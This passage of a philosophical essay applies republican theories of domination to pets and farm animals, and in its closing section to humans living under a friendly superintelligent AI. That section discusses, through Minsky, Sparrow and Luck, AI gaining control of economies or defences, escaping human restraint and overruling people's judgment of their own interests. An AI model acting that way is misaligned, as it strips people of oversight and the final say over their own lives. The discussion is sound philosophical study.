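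Citizenship would still change what the proxies argue for. An inspector checks whether a farmer has met the standard for hens, but an advocate for fellow citizens could ask why a member of the community should die when she stops being profitable. A review in Books & Ideas quotes Donaldson and Kymlicka's conclusion that the basic rights alone would rule out "virtually all existing practices of the animal-use industries", including current farming, hunting, zoos and the commercial pet trade.

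Canavan's thesis focuses more on relationships than on institutions. It treats freedom as something humans and animals create together, by recognising animals as individuals, accepting that everyone is interdependent, and widening what animals can do and decide. The thesis endorses guardians and councils to represent animals, but its most detailed examples come from sanctuaries. At VINE Sanctuary in Vermont, rescued animals mix freely with other species, and the fences are meant to protect them. An interviewee from another sanctuary described goats that chose to share their sleeping place with a pig.

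This is an attractive picture of living with animals, and it would give proxies better evidence about what their clients want. But it is an incomplete check on power. Canavan wants "a commitment to respect and responsiveness" to guide unequal relationships, and a keeper can abandon that commitment. If a sanctuary's new manager stopped listening to the goats, their good relationship with the old manager would not protect them.

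Canavan also treats escapes and attacks as forms of communication. But an animal's protest checks the keeper only if it changes what people do, and it can make things worse for the animal. Canavan cites the historian Jason Hribal, who found that zoos often respond to escapes and attacks by adding locks and electric fencing or selling the animal.

### A dog and a hen under four arrangements

The table shows how much each kind of reform would achieve for the spaniel and the free-range hen if the authorities enforced every law properly and each arrangement kept the protections of the one above it.

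Strict welfare law here means keepers must meet all of an animal's needs, whatever they keep her for, and inspectors visit often. Keepers may still sell animals or kill them humanely. Under guardianship with proxies, keepers must notify an independent advocate before they sell, breed from or kill an animal. The advocate can take any of the keeper's decisions to a tribunal, which decides according to the animal's interests, and can also campaign and sue to change the rules. A real chance to leave means the animal can walk away, has somewhere decent to go, and will not be brought back by force unless she is in danger or endangers others.

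| Arrangement | Powers left over the dog | Powers left over the hen | Egg farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present English law | Selling her, having her killed, breeding from her, and running her day within the welfare duty | Selling or slaughtering the flock, and choosing its breed and housing within the regulations | Continues |
| Strict welfare law | The same, but with fewer permitted ways to house, feed and handle her | The same, but with only good housing permitted | Continues, with dearer eggs |
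| Guardianship with proxies | Running her day, unless the advocate objects | Running the hen house and collecting eggs, unless the advocate objects | Continues only if old hens can retire |
| A real chance to leave | Persuading her to stay, and restraining her in danger | Persuading her to stay, and restraining her in danger | Perhaps continues in small flocks |

Strict welfare law would hardly affect the spaniel's daily life, because her owners already meet her needs. It would do much more for a guard dog living in a yard, whose keeper could no longer use the dog's work to excuse poor conditions, and it might transform the lives of caged hens. But keepers would still hold the gravest powers over their animals, so even on Lovett's account they would still dominate them in those matters.

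Proxies would bring the largest change. The spaniel's owners would have to convince a tribunal before selling her or having her killed, and they would probably succeed only if she were suffering badly or a move would be good for her. They would still decide when to walk her and what to feed her. An advocate could object if they walked her too little, but nobody could review every meal. Pettit allows that small powers may not matter much if they give nobody good reason for fear or deference, but control over food and walks may not be a small power to the dog.

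Farmers would find it much harder to operate under the proxies. Meat farming could not survive, because it depends on killing healthy animals, which no tribunal deciding by the animals' interests would allow. Egg farming needs slaughter only to keep eggs cheap. Suppose a hen lays profitably for a year and a half and would live for six years. A farm that always had 1,000 profitable hens would also have to feed 3,000 retired ones. About half of all chicks are male, so unless hatcheries could identify and remove male eggs before the chicks developed, someone would also have to keep 4,000 cockerels, and the income from 1,000 hens' eggs would have to support 8,000 birds.

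Some people would pay that much for eggs, and a household with three hens in the garden might not consider the cost. An advocate might still object to breeds that lay so many eggs that their bones weaken, and hens that laid fewer would make eggs even more expensive. Canavan imagines farms that would use animals' work without slaughtering them. Pigs would root up the ground before planting, sheep and cattle would keep the landscape open by grazing, and their manure would fertilise vegetables. Such a farm could get the tribunal's approval, but it would mainly sell vegetables.

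A chance to leave is a different kind of protection, because the animal can use it herself. Von Essen and Allen quote the philosopher Steven Wall, who denies that someone is really dominated if she is "perfectly free to walk away" without significant loss. Canavan's cat, Gustav, is almost that free. He comes in through the window when he likes, sometimes stays with neighbours, and could choose any day not to return. If his household could lock the window for good, he would be free only by permission, like anyone who passes Pettit's doorkeeper. But Canavan says that Swedish law protects cats' freedom of movement, so Gustav may have more than permission.

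It would be harder to give the spaniel the same chance. She would need safe streets and other households ready to take her in, and the law would have to stop requiring her owners to keep her under control at all times. Even then, affection might keep her with someone who treats her badly. The hen would need another hen house nearby, because a fox is likely to kill a hen who leaves the only one. A farmer whose birds could move to a neighbour's would have to offer good food and shelter to make them stay, which might work for small flocks in a village but hardly for a barn of thousands.

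Leaving also protects an animal only from what she can notice. A hen who is fed well on the morning of her slaughter has no reason to leave. Even an animal who gets away may still be property under the law. Canavan describes Yvonne, a cow who fled a German dairy farm and hid in the woods for months, until she joined another farmer's herd and was caught. A sanctuary then bought her, so her safety depended on a sale. Without proxies, being able to leave would do little to limit the keeper's powers to sell and kill.

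With both protections, the spaniel's guardians would lose nearly every power that made them resemble masters. They could still pull her back from the kerb when a lorry was coming, and her advocate would want them to, because she cannot safely cross a main road alone.

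## Whether the animals' dependence justifies the power over them

Somebody has to hold the spaniel's lead near a main road, and if a lump appears on her leg, somebody has to decide whether a vet should remove it. Her owners can therefore accept the argument's first three premises and still reply that, even if they dominate her and this is bad for her, nobody could look after her otherwise. This defence conflicts with the fourth premise, which is that nothing justifies creating or maintaining a keeper's power.

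Breeding has left most domesticated animals unable to live well without human help, and the defence starts from this dependence. Nobody can help the animals without having power over them, because they won't choose care such as vaccination for themselves. Parents have similar power over small children for the same reason, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong their children by having it. The defence concludes that keepers who act as good parents would do no wrong either.

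The animals' dependence is a much stronger reason for keeping power over them than for creating that power. Parents must feed their hungry child, but that duty does not explain why it was acceptable to have her.

### Parents as masters

Republican theorists have written little about child-rearing. The philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that their theory condemns much of what parents may now do. Small children lack the authority to decide on procedures or to control those in charge, so Lovett's test of known procedures and Pettit's test of control by the people affected do not fit them. Gheaus therefore counts adults' power over children as dominating unless the children's interests fully justify how society has arranged it. She thinks this test suits anyone who cannot give or withhold consent, which would include animals.

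By this test, parents dominate their children. People who have a baby become its legal parents without anyone checking whether they are fit. They may refuse a vaccination, dismiss a nanny the child loves, or move to another city and end her friendships. They generally lose their rights only if the authorities detect abuse or neglect. Parents can't answer the charge by saying that the child would be worse off with nobody to raise her, because even very bad parents are better than none. Gheaus points out that republicans rightly condemned Roman fathers' power of life and death over their children. Dog owners give the same answer when they say their dog would starve without them, and they too have the power of life and death.

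Gheaus thinks parents should keep some of this power. They make many small decisions every day, often with no time to weigh everyone's interests, and they sometimes choose a family outing that suits them better than the child. Children also need intimate, lasting relationships with the people who raise them, and constant monitoring would destroy that intimacy. So children have an interest in being raised by people who can set back their interests with impunity, although they have no interest in those people doing so. Gheaus calls this domination regrettable but thinks that removing it entirely would deprive children of too much.

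The parents' power over the child must still be as small as possible, even if this means giving up a little of the child's well-being. Gheaus objects most to the parents' monopoly of care, meaning their right to exclude other adults from the child's life. Pettit had already observed that being the only doctor or police officer around gives someone power over anyone who may need help. Gheaus proposes compulsory day care and secular godparents, whom the parents could not cut off from the child at will. A teenager who had fallen out with her parents could then stay with an adult she already trusted. Several adults who saw a child regularly would also be more likely to notice abuse, without inspectors having to visit every home.

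### What a dog's care requires

Gheaus writes about children, but the same test works quite well for a keeper's powers. The spaniel needs her owners to be able to restrain her near traffic, choose her food and take her to the vet against her will. She probably also needs them to have some discretion, because they might soon see her as a burden if they had to justify every walk to an advocate. But she does not need them to be able to sell her to the highest bidder or have her killed while she is healthy, since they could look after her exactly as they do now without either power.

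The remedy for monopoly would work for dogs too. A neighbour who walked the spaniel every Sunday could have a legal right to go on seeing her, and to take her in if her owners no longer wanted her. Her owners could not keep her from the dog next door, with whom she was friends, merely because they had quarrelled with his owners.

Licensing dog owners might even be easier than licensing parents. Gheaus sees a good republican case for licensing parents but worries that experts disagree about good parenting, that much of it happens in private, and that refusing a licence could separate a child from her birth parents. A puppy has no relationship yet with the stranger who wants to buy her, so refusing him a licence would not break any bond.

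The comparison with parents does little to justify egg farmers' power over their hens. A barn of several thousand hens has no intimacy to protect, and the farmer has discretion over when they die because it helps him make a living.

The comparison is also incomplete for dogs. Gheaus, in *Having slaves and raising children*, notes that a benevolent slave-owner who reads Pettit can free his slaves, whereas a parent who gave up custody would hardly help the child. Gheaus adds that the solution cannot be for everyone to stop having children. Like the parent, the spaniel's owners would not help her by turning her out. But people could stop breeding dogs, and no dog would then need the care that justifies the owners' power.

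### Healey and Pepper's case from legitimacy

Healey and Pepper argue that people should stop keeping pets. Their case does not depend on republican freedom. They ask whether people's power over pets is legitimate, meaning morally acceptable as a relation between ruler and subject. They judge this by whether the subjects have unanswerable complaints against people imposing or maintaining that power. They start from the liberal principle that no individual naturally has authority over another.

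Healey and Pepper agree with republicans that a keeper's kindness does not settle the matter, and that the complaint is about a relation that laws and customs maintain. But republicans ask whether anything checks the power, while Healey and Pepper ask what could justify it to those under it. Suppose an incorruptible tribunal supervised the spaniel's owners. A republican might be satisfied, but Healey and Pepper would still ask why anyone had made her need supervised owners. Their argument also works without the first premise, because it covers the power that owners use every day as well as the power they leave unused.

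They present three complaints on behalf of pets. One is that people set back pets' interest in self-determination. The other two concern the reasons for having power over pets and the risks that power creates. Both bear directly on the argument that pets' dependence justifies the power.

The complaint about reasons begins with what Healey and Pepper call moral independence. Each person has their own life to lead, so nobody may make you chop their firewood merely because they would enjoy the fire more than you would mind the chopping. Healey and Pepper think the same limit protects young children, people with dementia and every animal that has preferences and can act on them. From this they derive the "subject-focused constraint", under which a power can be justified only by the interests of those under it, not by the interests of whoever holds it.

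This rules out most of the reasons people give for getting a pet, such as wanting company, practising before they have a baby, or teaching their children about death. Owners may still enjoy having a dog, as parents enjoy having a child, but their enjoyment cannot justify their power. Commercial egg farming fails the same test because farmers keep hens for their eggs.

It does not rule out the defence from dependence, which appeals to what the spaniel herself needs. But her owners cannot justify their power by her apparent acceptance of them, since a wagging tail may show that she is happy but not that she has agreed to anything. In *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) considers political communities shared by humans and animals, and doubts that animals who go along with a group's norms are accepting its authority in the intentional way that legitimacy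 requires. He defers the question of how such a community might become acceptable to its animal members, and concentrates on the humans who would have to make sacrifices for it.

### The child in the pond

Healey and Pepper answer the defence from dependence with a second requirement, the "source constraint". Under this constraint, someone who is culpably responsible for a problem cannot legitimately hold power over those who face it, even if that power is necessary to solve the problem for them.

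Healey and Pepper accept that owners often must exercise power over pets who need them, but they deny that this need can justify the practice of keeping pets, because people created the need. They illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Three bystanders can save him, but only if they follow her instructions, since nobody else knows the area well enough to direct them. They have a duty to obey her, but they can also complain that she arranged the emergency in order to rule them, so her power over them is not legitimate.

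Anna endangers one person and orders other people about, whereas the spaniel is both in need and under orders. The example would be closer to the spaniel's case if Anna pushed in a child who could get out only by following her instructions. The child would seem to have an even stronger complaint than the bystanders, so this change does not weaken the argument.

A more serious difference is that the child was safe and dry until Anna pushed him, while the spaniel did not exist until a breeder mated her parents. Healey and Pepper compare pet keeping with a world in which nobody keeps pets, and say this power would not be needed there. That is true, but the spaniel would not be better off in that world, because she would never have existed. If her life is good on the whole, and no better life was ever open to her, she may have nothing to complain about.

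But a good life cannot excuse everything that was necessary to bring it about. A planter might arrange the birth of a child solely to own him, and then treat him kindly. The boy would not otherwise have existed and is glad to be alive, but he can still object to being a slave. His best complaint is that the planter could free him and won't. The spaniel's owners could give up their power to sell or kill her, but they could not give up all their power over her without leaving her much worse off. The planter's case is therefore a strong objection to the powers that her care does not require, but a much less clear objection to having bred her.

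The word "culpably" also causes difficulty. Pushing a child into a pond is obviously wrong because he may drown, but it is less obvious why someone who carefully breeds a healthy puppy for a good home is culpable. If the reason is that the puppy will live under illegitimate power, the source constraint assumes what Healey and Pepper want to prove. They need another reason, and they have two candidates. The breeder creates a dependent animal to satisfy human wishes, and he exposes her to serious risks.

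Owners may reply that they are not responsible for any of this, since people domesticated dogs thousands of years ago. Healey and Pepper compare them to British and American men born in the early nineteenth century, who did not create the institutions that gave them power over women but could choose whether to uphold those institutions. Breeders, owners, legislators and citizens without pets are responsible to different degrees for keeping the practice going.

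This is a good answer to someone who orders a puppy from a breeder. It is less convincing when someone takes in an abandoned dog, because that person adds nothing to the demand for puppies and may save the dog's life. Healey accepts that rescued pets are often a different matter. Pepper is more suspicious, observing in Justice Everywhere's *The Heart Wants What It Wants (But That Doesn’t Make It Right)* that people whom a shelter turns down often buy a pet elsewhere, which suggests that they mainly wanted a pet for themselves. That may be true of many of them, but the subject-focused constraint concerns what justifies a power, not why someone wants it. If a lonely man adopts an old greyhound for company, her need for a home can still justify his power over her.

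### Are pets like children?

One objection is that if creating a dependent creature is wrong, having a baby seems wrong too. Healey and Pepper first reply that parental power can itself be illegitimate, as Gheaus's work suggests, so we cannot simply assume that it is acceptable and extend that assumption to pets.

They also say that the usual defence of parental power, that somebody must have power over a child once she exists, takes for granted that people may have children. It is hard to see how whatever makes having children permissible, perhaps rights over one's own body and reproduction, would also permit people to breed dogs. In Justice Everywhere's *The Ethics of Keeping Pets*, Pepper adds that dependence is unavoidable at the beginning and end of human life, whereas dogs depend on people as pets only because people choose to have pets.

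This reply fits badly with the subject-focused constraint, under which the interests of the powerful can never help to justify their power. A woman's rights over her body explain why nobody may stop her from having a baby, but they protect her interests, not the baby's. Under the constraint, then, they do not answer any complaint the child might have about being born into dependence. Healey and Pepper avoid the problem by neither defending nor denying the claim that people may have children. Anyone who is sure that parents do nothing wrong needs an answer to the child that does not depend on the parents' rights. The most natural answer is that the child will probably have a good life, but a dog breeder could say the same of his puppies.

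Their final reply is the most persuasive. Parents are supposed to raise their children to become independent, and people would be appalled by parents who tried to keep a child helpless for life. But owners expect a pet to remain under their control until she dies. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whom Healey and Pepper quote, say the duty to foster independence makes raising a child "very different from having a pet".

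But children have an interest in becoming independent largely because they can grow into adults who run their own lives, which the spaniel cannot do. Peter, the man with a severe cognitive disability in the imagined country, will also depend on others all his life, and his parents do not wrong him by continuing to care for him. Cochrane notes that children and seriously disabled people have had to rely on others' activism and goodwill to become full members of society, and that most people now accept them as such. Lifelong dependence alone therefore does not make a carer's power illegitimate.

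But Peter's parents did not try to make him dependent. Suppose a couple deliberately conceived a child who would never be able to leave home, because they wanted company in their old age. Many people would find this disturbing even if they expected the child to be happy. Breeders have done something similar to dogs for generations by selecting for docility and playfulness. Owners often add to this dependence by controlling where a dog goes and whom she meets, so she never learns to manage more for herself. At the least, the comparison with children suggests that owners should let a dog do as much for herself as she safely can.

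### Goodin's four conditions

The complaint about risk draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin's 1985 book *Protecting the Vulnerable*. Goodin objects to arrangements that expose people to harm by making them dependent when society could arrange things differently. Healey and Pepper give the examples of homelessness, unemployment and the traditional position of wives. Goodin does not object to dependence itself, since everyone depends on others at times, but he thinks a relationship becomes especially dangerous when it meets four conditions. The spaniel's relationship with her owners meets all four.

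| Goodin's condition | The spaniel now | With an independent advocate and a neighbour who has a right to care for her |
|---|---|---|
| The balance of power is unequal | Her owners decide nearly everything | Still unequal, but less so |
| The weaker party needs what the relationship provides to protect vital interests | She needs food, shelter and medical care | She still needs them |
| The weaker party has no other source | She usually has nowhere else to go | The neighbour can provide them |
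| The stronger party has discretion over what the weaker one needs | Her owners choose how to meet her needs, within the law | The advocate can challenge their decisions |

Someone with power over an animal may harm her through ignorance of her needs, through indifference, or by using her for their own ends. Such harm occurs in practice. Justice Everywhere cites estimates of 1.1 million homeless cats and dogs in the UK, about 970,000 of them cats living on the streets. Of roughly a million pet rabbits, many with owners who presumably mean well, 190,000 live in inadequate housing and 46% live without another rabbit, although rabbits are highly social.

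This complaint concerns how likely the spaniel is to come to harm, so Carter and Kramer could accept it. But it leaves more room for reform than the complaint about reasons. The changes in the table would deal with two of Goodin's conditions and ease a third. Small children meet all four conditions too, and Gheaus responds by proposing that they have more carers. A critic who wants dog breeding to end because of the risks has to show that too much danger would remain after similar reforms.

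Healey and Pepper doubt that reform could go far enough. Most proposals protect pets' welfare but leave the power relations unchanged. People also want to choose their pets, to have their love and obedience, and to make them fit into a human household, all of which require a great deal of power. Healey and Pepper think any reform that made this power legitimate would end pet keeping "as people know and love it". They may well be right, but a household that shared its dog with the neighbours and answered to an advocate would still be living with a dog, and they say they do not object to every relationship between humans and animals.

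### Subordination without cruelty

Bell and Wang, who allow any use of animals that is not cruel, would reject the subject-focused constraint, at least for animals. In their view, a person's wish for company or a turkey dinner can help justify power over an animal. According to Ebert and colleagues, Bell and Wang argue that Christianity, Confucianism and Buddhism all place humans above animals but also require compassion. They think cruelty is wrong because animals suffer and because people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be cruel to humans. They also think people owe more to the animals in their care, partly because these animals depend on them and partly because the relationship is good for humans.

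Bell and Wang's main argument is that equality between humans and animals would have absurd consequences. If animals had the same basic rights as people, everyone should be as outraged by the killing of a cat as by a murder, and should want the killer punished the same way. Bell, who has eaten cat and physically punished the family's cats, would be a monster. They think he clearly isn't one and conclude that the theory must be wrong.

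Ebert and colleagues reply that Bell can have acted wrongly without being a monster. Punishment, for example, may depend on how far someone has defied the norms of their society, and most societies permit people to kill animals. They also object that Bell and Wang appeal to common intuitions about animals when the dispute is about whether the customs that shaped those intuitions are defensible.

Their other main criticism is that "cruelty" has no clear meaning in the theory. One of the family's cats, Didi, spent the last two weeks of his life in terrible pain. Another, Xiao Bao, jumped from an unsecured window on the twenty-second floor after someone sprayed him with water for scratching the furniture. Bell and Wang regret his death but do not think anyone treated him cruelly. If the rule permits all this, it gives a dependent animal very little protection.

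Ebert and colleagues show that Bell and Wang have not made their case, but they do not refute every view that ranks humans above animals. They mention two philosophers, Jeff McMahan and Shelly Kagan, who hold such views but think eating meat is usually very hard to justify. Someone could agree that a human life matters more than a dog's and still deny that owners may do what they like with a dog.

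A more modest defence of keeping pets would let human interests count without overriding the animal's. On this view, people may keep a dog partly for company as long as the arrangement is also good for her. Many human relationships work like this, including most jobs. Healey and Pepper would point out that a dog, unlike an employee, can neither agree to the arrangement nor leave it. That makes it more important for someone independent to judge whether she benefits, but it does not prove that her owners' pleasure in her company must count for nothing.

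### Animals already alive

If Healey and Pepper are right, nobody should turn a pet out of the house. Healey says people must give existing pets the best lives they can, which will often mean exercising power over them, though some animals could have more freedom than they do now. Pepper holds that everyone shares this duty, including people without pets. In Justice Everywhere, Pepper suggests adopting a shelter animal, walking an elderly neighbour's dog, or giving time or money to a shelter. Releasing animals who cannot look after themselves would add to the injustice they have already suffered, and many would prefer to stay with the people they know.

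So the spaniel's owners should keep her. Her dependence justifies their power over her, but only the powers that her care requires. It also gives them a reason to welcome an advocate for her or a second household that could care for her.

Breeding is a separate question. LSE's *Pets and Dependency* asks whether people may bring companion animals into existence merely to keep them, even if nobody owns them. Pepper thinks they may not, and says people should stop breeding, buying and selling pets. In Justice Everywhere, Pepper suggests starting with stricter rules for breeders, limits on imports or a ban on sales, together with licences and compulsory insurance for owners. Pepper admits that few of these measures are politically feasible, but Healey and Pepper reply that the difficulty of ending a practice does not make it just.

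### The power to stop animals from breeding

Ending the practice would also require people to use power over animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, object that it would unjustly coerce animals in their reproductive lives. Healey and Pepper take no position on how to manage the transition, but they answer that living with companion animals also requires controlling their reproduction to a significant degree. An owner who breeds a dog decides when and with whom she mates, and usually what happens to her puppies.

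How much coercion it would take to stop animals from breeding depends on the animal. Commercial hens hatch in incubators, so hatcheries could end a breed by switching the machines off, without touching a hen. Many pedigree dogs mate only when their owners arrange it, so those owners could simply stop. But owners of cats who roam would have to neuter them or keep them indoors.

Pepper argues in Justice Everywhere that owners must prevent their animals from breeding if the young would need to live with humans to survive. Pepper thinks this interference is justified because it stops people from creating more animals who are extremely vulnerable. But the subject-focused constraint makes that difficult to defend. If a vet neuters a cat to help end pet keeping, the operation serves a cause that is not the cat's own. Sometimes neutering also protects her health or spares her a dangerous pregnancy,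 and then her own interests can justify it. Otherwise, Pepper needs an exception to the constraint. Healey and Pepper allow that people may sometimes use another person's body to save lives in an emergency, but preventing the birth of kittens who would probably have good homes is hardly an emergency.

### Abolition and regrettable domination

Healey and Pepper conclude that there is a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. Stronger reasons could outweigh it, so their conclusion does not imply that abolition is always a duty. Healey considers the case overwhelming once the environmental damage that pets cause is added, but that damage has nothing to do with domination. A breed of dog that ate only kitchen scraps would weaken the environmental case but not the objection to owners' power over their pets.

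Someone could accept much of their criticism and draw a weaker conclusion, that some domination of animals is regrettable but permissible. Gheaus says this about parents, provided that the weaker party needs the relationship, the power is no greater than good care requires, and society keeps looking for ways to reduce it. A household with a rescued dog could meet these conditions if the law took away its power to sell her or have her killed for convenience. Present owners do not meet the conditions, however kind they are, because the law gives them far more power than good care requires.

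The weaker conclusion does not by itself permit people to breed more dogs. A puppy who does not yet exist needs no care, so a breeder cannot justify creating her by pointing to needs she will have only if he creates her. He has to argue that a good life under limited power is worth giving her, or that human companionship is a reason to breed her. Healey and Pepper exclude the second reason, but they do not show that the first must fail. Their argument may therefore not rule out keeping pets in good homes, if the practice is reformed. It would rule out egg farms that send healthy hens to slaughter, because no hen needs anyone to have the power to kill her when she stops laying.

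## Whether humans kept well by a friendly AI would be unfree

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported a warning from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky said that if computers ever got control of a country's economy or nuclear defences, humans might never get it back. They would survive at the computers' "sufferance", and if they were lucky the computers "might decide to keep us as pets".

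Minsky expected a machine to match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which was far too soon. But he also saw why people might be unable to unplug a computer they had come to fear. He told Darrach that switching off a system that runs a whole economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. People could therefore be in a computer's power even if the off switch worked, because they would depend on it much as a spaniel depends on her owners.

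Minsky thought becoming pets was the best that people could hope for after a disaster, but Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, came to like the idea. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that Wozniak told a technology conference in Texas that he had once been scared of intelligent machines taking charge. He now expected them to treat people much as people treat dogs, and thought this would "turn out really good for humans". He thought the machines would be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, including humans, and would help people because people were the "gods originally". He expected all this to take hundreds of years.

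Wozniak's reasons concern how well the machines would look after people. The spaniel's owners look after her very well, but they are also allowed to have her neutered, sell her or have her killed.

### Living at the machine's sufferance

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that good treatment by a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at almost everything, would not solve the main problem. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he criticises researchers who hope to make such an AI "friendly", so that it stays well disposed towards humans. He calls this the problem of ensuring "that AI does not eat us".

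Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under even a friendly superintelligent AI, writing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Sparrow applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. The AI could interfere in choices that people are able to make, and nothing would force it to respect their interests as they see them. If it left them alone, it would do so because it wanted to, and they would be as unfree as the slave of a kind master.

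Much of the argument depends on the claim that people could not restrain such an AI. Sparrow takes this claim from the writers he is criticising, who mostly believe that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power. That is why they worry about its motives, since people who could reliably control an AI would have much less need for it to be friendly. Sparrow's opponents therefore can't easily reject his premise. Someone who thinks that people could control a superintelligence can reject it, but an AI that people could control would not be in the position of a pet's owner.

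Sparrow considers three ways in which a friendly AI might escape the charge.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Interference for people's own good leaves them free only if they can resist it when they disagree. In Pettit's example of the same problem, lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, even though their whole job is to protect people.

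Perhaps, then, the AI would ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, acting as an executive rather than a legislature. Sparrow thinks this suggestion has some merit, since people can often use AI as a tool for their own ends. But republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. If nobody could overthrow the AI, it would consult people only because it chose to.

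The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is guaranteed never to turn on people, because it is created wanting to serve them and never wants to change. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he answers that people would still be subject to the AI's will because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

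The distinction between being unwilling to interfere and being unable to is easy to draw for a human master, who may be kind for forty years and then lose his temper. It is harder to draw for a machine whose design fixes what it wants. Pettit accepts that a phobia can be an obstacle to interference because it disables a person, and a design that made hostile wishes impossible would seem to disable an AI similarly. If engineers could build such an AI, a republican might have to admit that it had no power to interfere out of hostility.

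Sparrow doubts that they could. He also wonders whether something with such limits would count as an agent at all, and he fears that its fixed idea of human interests would come to differ from what people themselves want. The doubt about agency is the weakest of the three. Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of them. Even a team of lifeguards with a few ready-made plans qualifies, so an AI with a limited range of possible wishes surely would.

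The worry about fixed ideas is more serious and suggests that Sparrow asks for too little. An AI that could never act against people's interests might still overrule them whenever it thought they had misjudged those interests. It would be like Bob when he keeps Andrea's key too long. To be free of the AI's power, people would also need the final say over what their interests were.

### Would people have to please it?

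Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. An AI will probably have no eyes, and he doubts that looking into its security cameras would reassure people. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and he expects humans would do the same for an AI, for fear that it would turn against them. Worrying about how the AI would react would also make it harder for them to plan. He adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to spend their days anticipating the wishes of someone powerful.

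This picture is convincing for life under an AI whose goodwill is uncertain, but it fits a reliably friendly AI less well. A dog begs because begging works, but people would have no reason to flatter an AI that would care for them just as well if they were rude to it. If they still felt they had to please it, that would probably be because they doubted its friendliness or suspected that they had to earn its favour. Defenders of negative liberty can object in either case, since both affect what people can safely do. If people had no such doubts, Sparrow's remaining complaint would be that they lived by the AI's permission.

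Sparrow describes the test as a way to find out whether people *feel* dominated, assuming that their feelings are usually accurate. In Pettit's version, the test is whether they have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel. The difference could matter a lot, because a superintelligent AI might be very good at making people feel at ease. Wozniak's comfort at the prospect of being kept by an AI would be some evidence against domination only in Sparrow's version.

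Sparrow adds that people could never have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence. Kolodny's theory would not support this claim, even though it resembles his complaint about inferiority. As Pettit reports, Kolodny thinks people can be inferior only to "individual, natural persons", and an AI is not one. Sparrow's choice of Pettit's theory suits his purpose, because Pettit places no such restriction on who can dominate.

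### Should people stop building AI?

Sparrow concludes that a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster for human freedom. He admits that he struggles to form an opinion on how likely one is. But if AI research really might produce one, he thinks people must reconsider whether to do such research at all, and he calls trying to make AI friendly "a distraction".

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, argues that people should not build an AI if becoming its pets would be the best possible outcome and still a bad one. Luck compares developing AI to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that left everyone unharmed but traumatised, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds.

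Luck notes that this assumes the other options are no worse, which is a large assumption. A passenger might board even that plane to escape a burning city. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he insists they should see this as a "threat rather than promise". His argument therefore gives a strong reason against building a superintelligence, but other reasons could outweigh it.

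It also does not show that work on friendliness is a distraction. People who cannot stop others from building a superintelligence have good reason to want it to be friendly, just as a slave who cannot escape has good reason to hope for a kind master. Someone could campaign against the research and still want the researchers who carry on to work on friendliness.

Sparrow suspects that people neglect the question of power partly because negative liberty is so influential in their culture, and partly because rich technologists fund much of the work on friendly AI. He may be right about both, but we can't answer a question by examining the motives of the people who ask it.

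### God and the benevolent aliens

Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people and reduce their freedom. He denies that this loss must make its existence bad. He first sets out Sparrow's argument as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want there to be a friendly super-AI.
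4. Therefore people should not want there to be a friendly super-AI.

The third premise depends on the AI's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. God would have that capacity too, so Luck replaces "a friendly super-AI" with "God" and gets an argument that we should not want God to exist.

Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and unaffected by irrational influences. Such a God would know which action was best and would always do it. But Luck's argument requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. This God might never intervene in the world, as long as God could.

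Sparrow's answers then also apply to God. A perfectly good God would interfere only for good reasons and might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not resist or remove God from power. God cannot want to do wrong, but most believers don't conclude that God isn't an agent. Luck points out that most of us cannot want to torture a child for fun, and we are agents too. People also could not look God in the eye as equals.

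So anyone convinced by Sparrow should apparently hope that there is no God. Luck expects this to trouble "pro-theists", people who would like God to exist whether or not they believe in God. He makes the same point about an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere in human choices at will, and good enough to do so only when it was right. He thinks that wishing no such civilisation existed would be a particularly bad case of putting humans at the centre of everything.

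The example of the aliens shows a gap in the third premise. A slave's reason to want his master to lose power over him is not a reason to want the master never to have been born. People could be glad that the aliens exist, since the aliens' lives are presumably worth living, and still wish that they could not reach the earth. This response is less promising for God, whose power is supposed to be part of what God is. Sparrow would say that it does not work for AI either, since he thinks a superintelligence could escape human control.

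Another difference helps Sparrow more. Nobody decides whether God or the aliens exist, but people would have to build the AI, and his conclusion is about whether they should. The same difference arose between looking after a spaniel who is already alive and breeding another one. People could accept a benevolent power that had always existed and still object if a company set out to create one with power over them all.

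Even so, Luck's comparison is a challenge for republicans who would welcome God. They have to say either that God's power takes away no freedom, which would imply that the slave of a sufficiently good master is also free, or that the loss of freedom is worth it. The second answer is much more plausible, and it is roughly what Luck wants them to say about AI.

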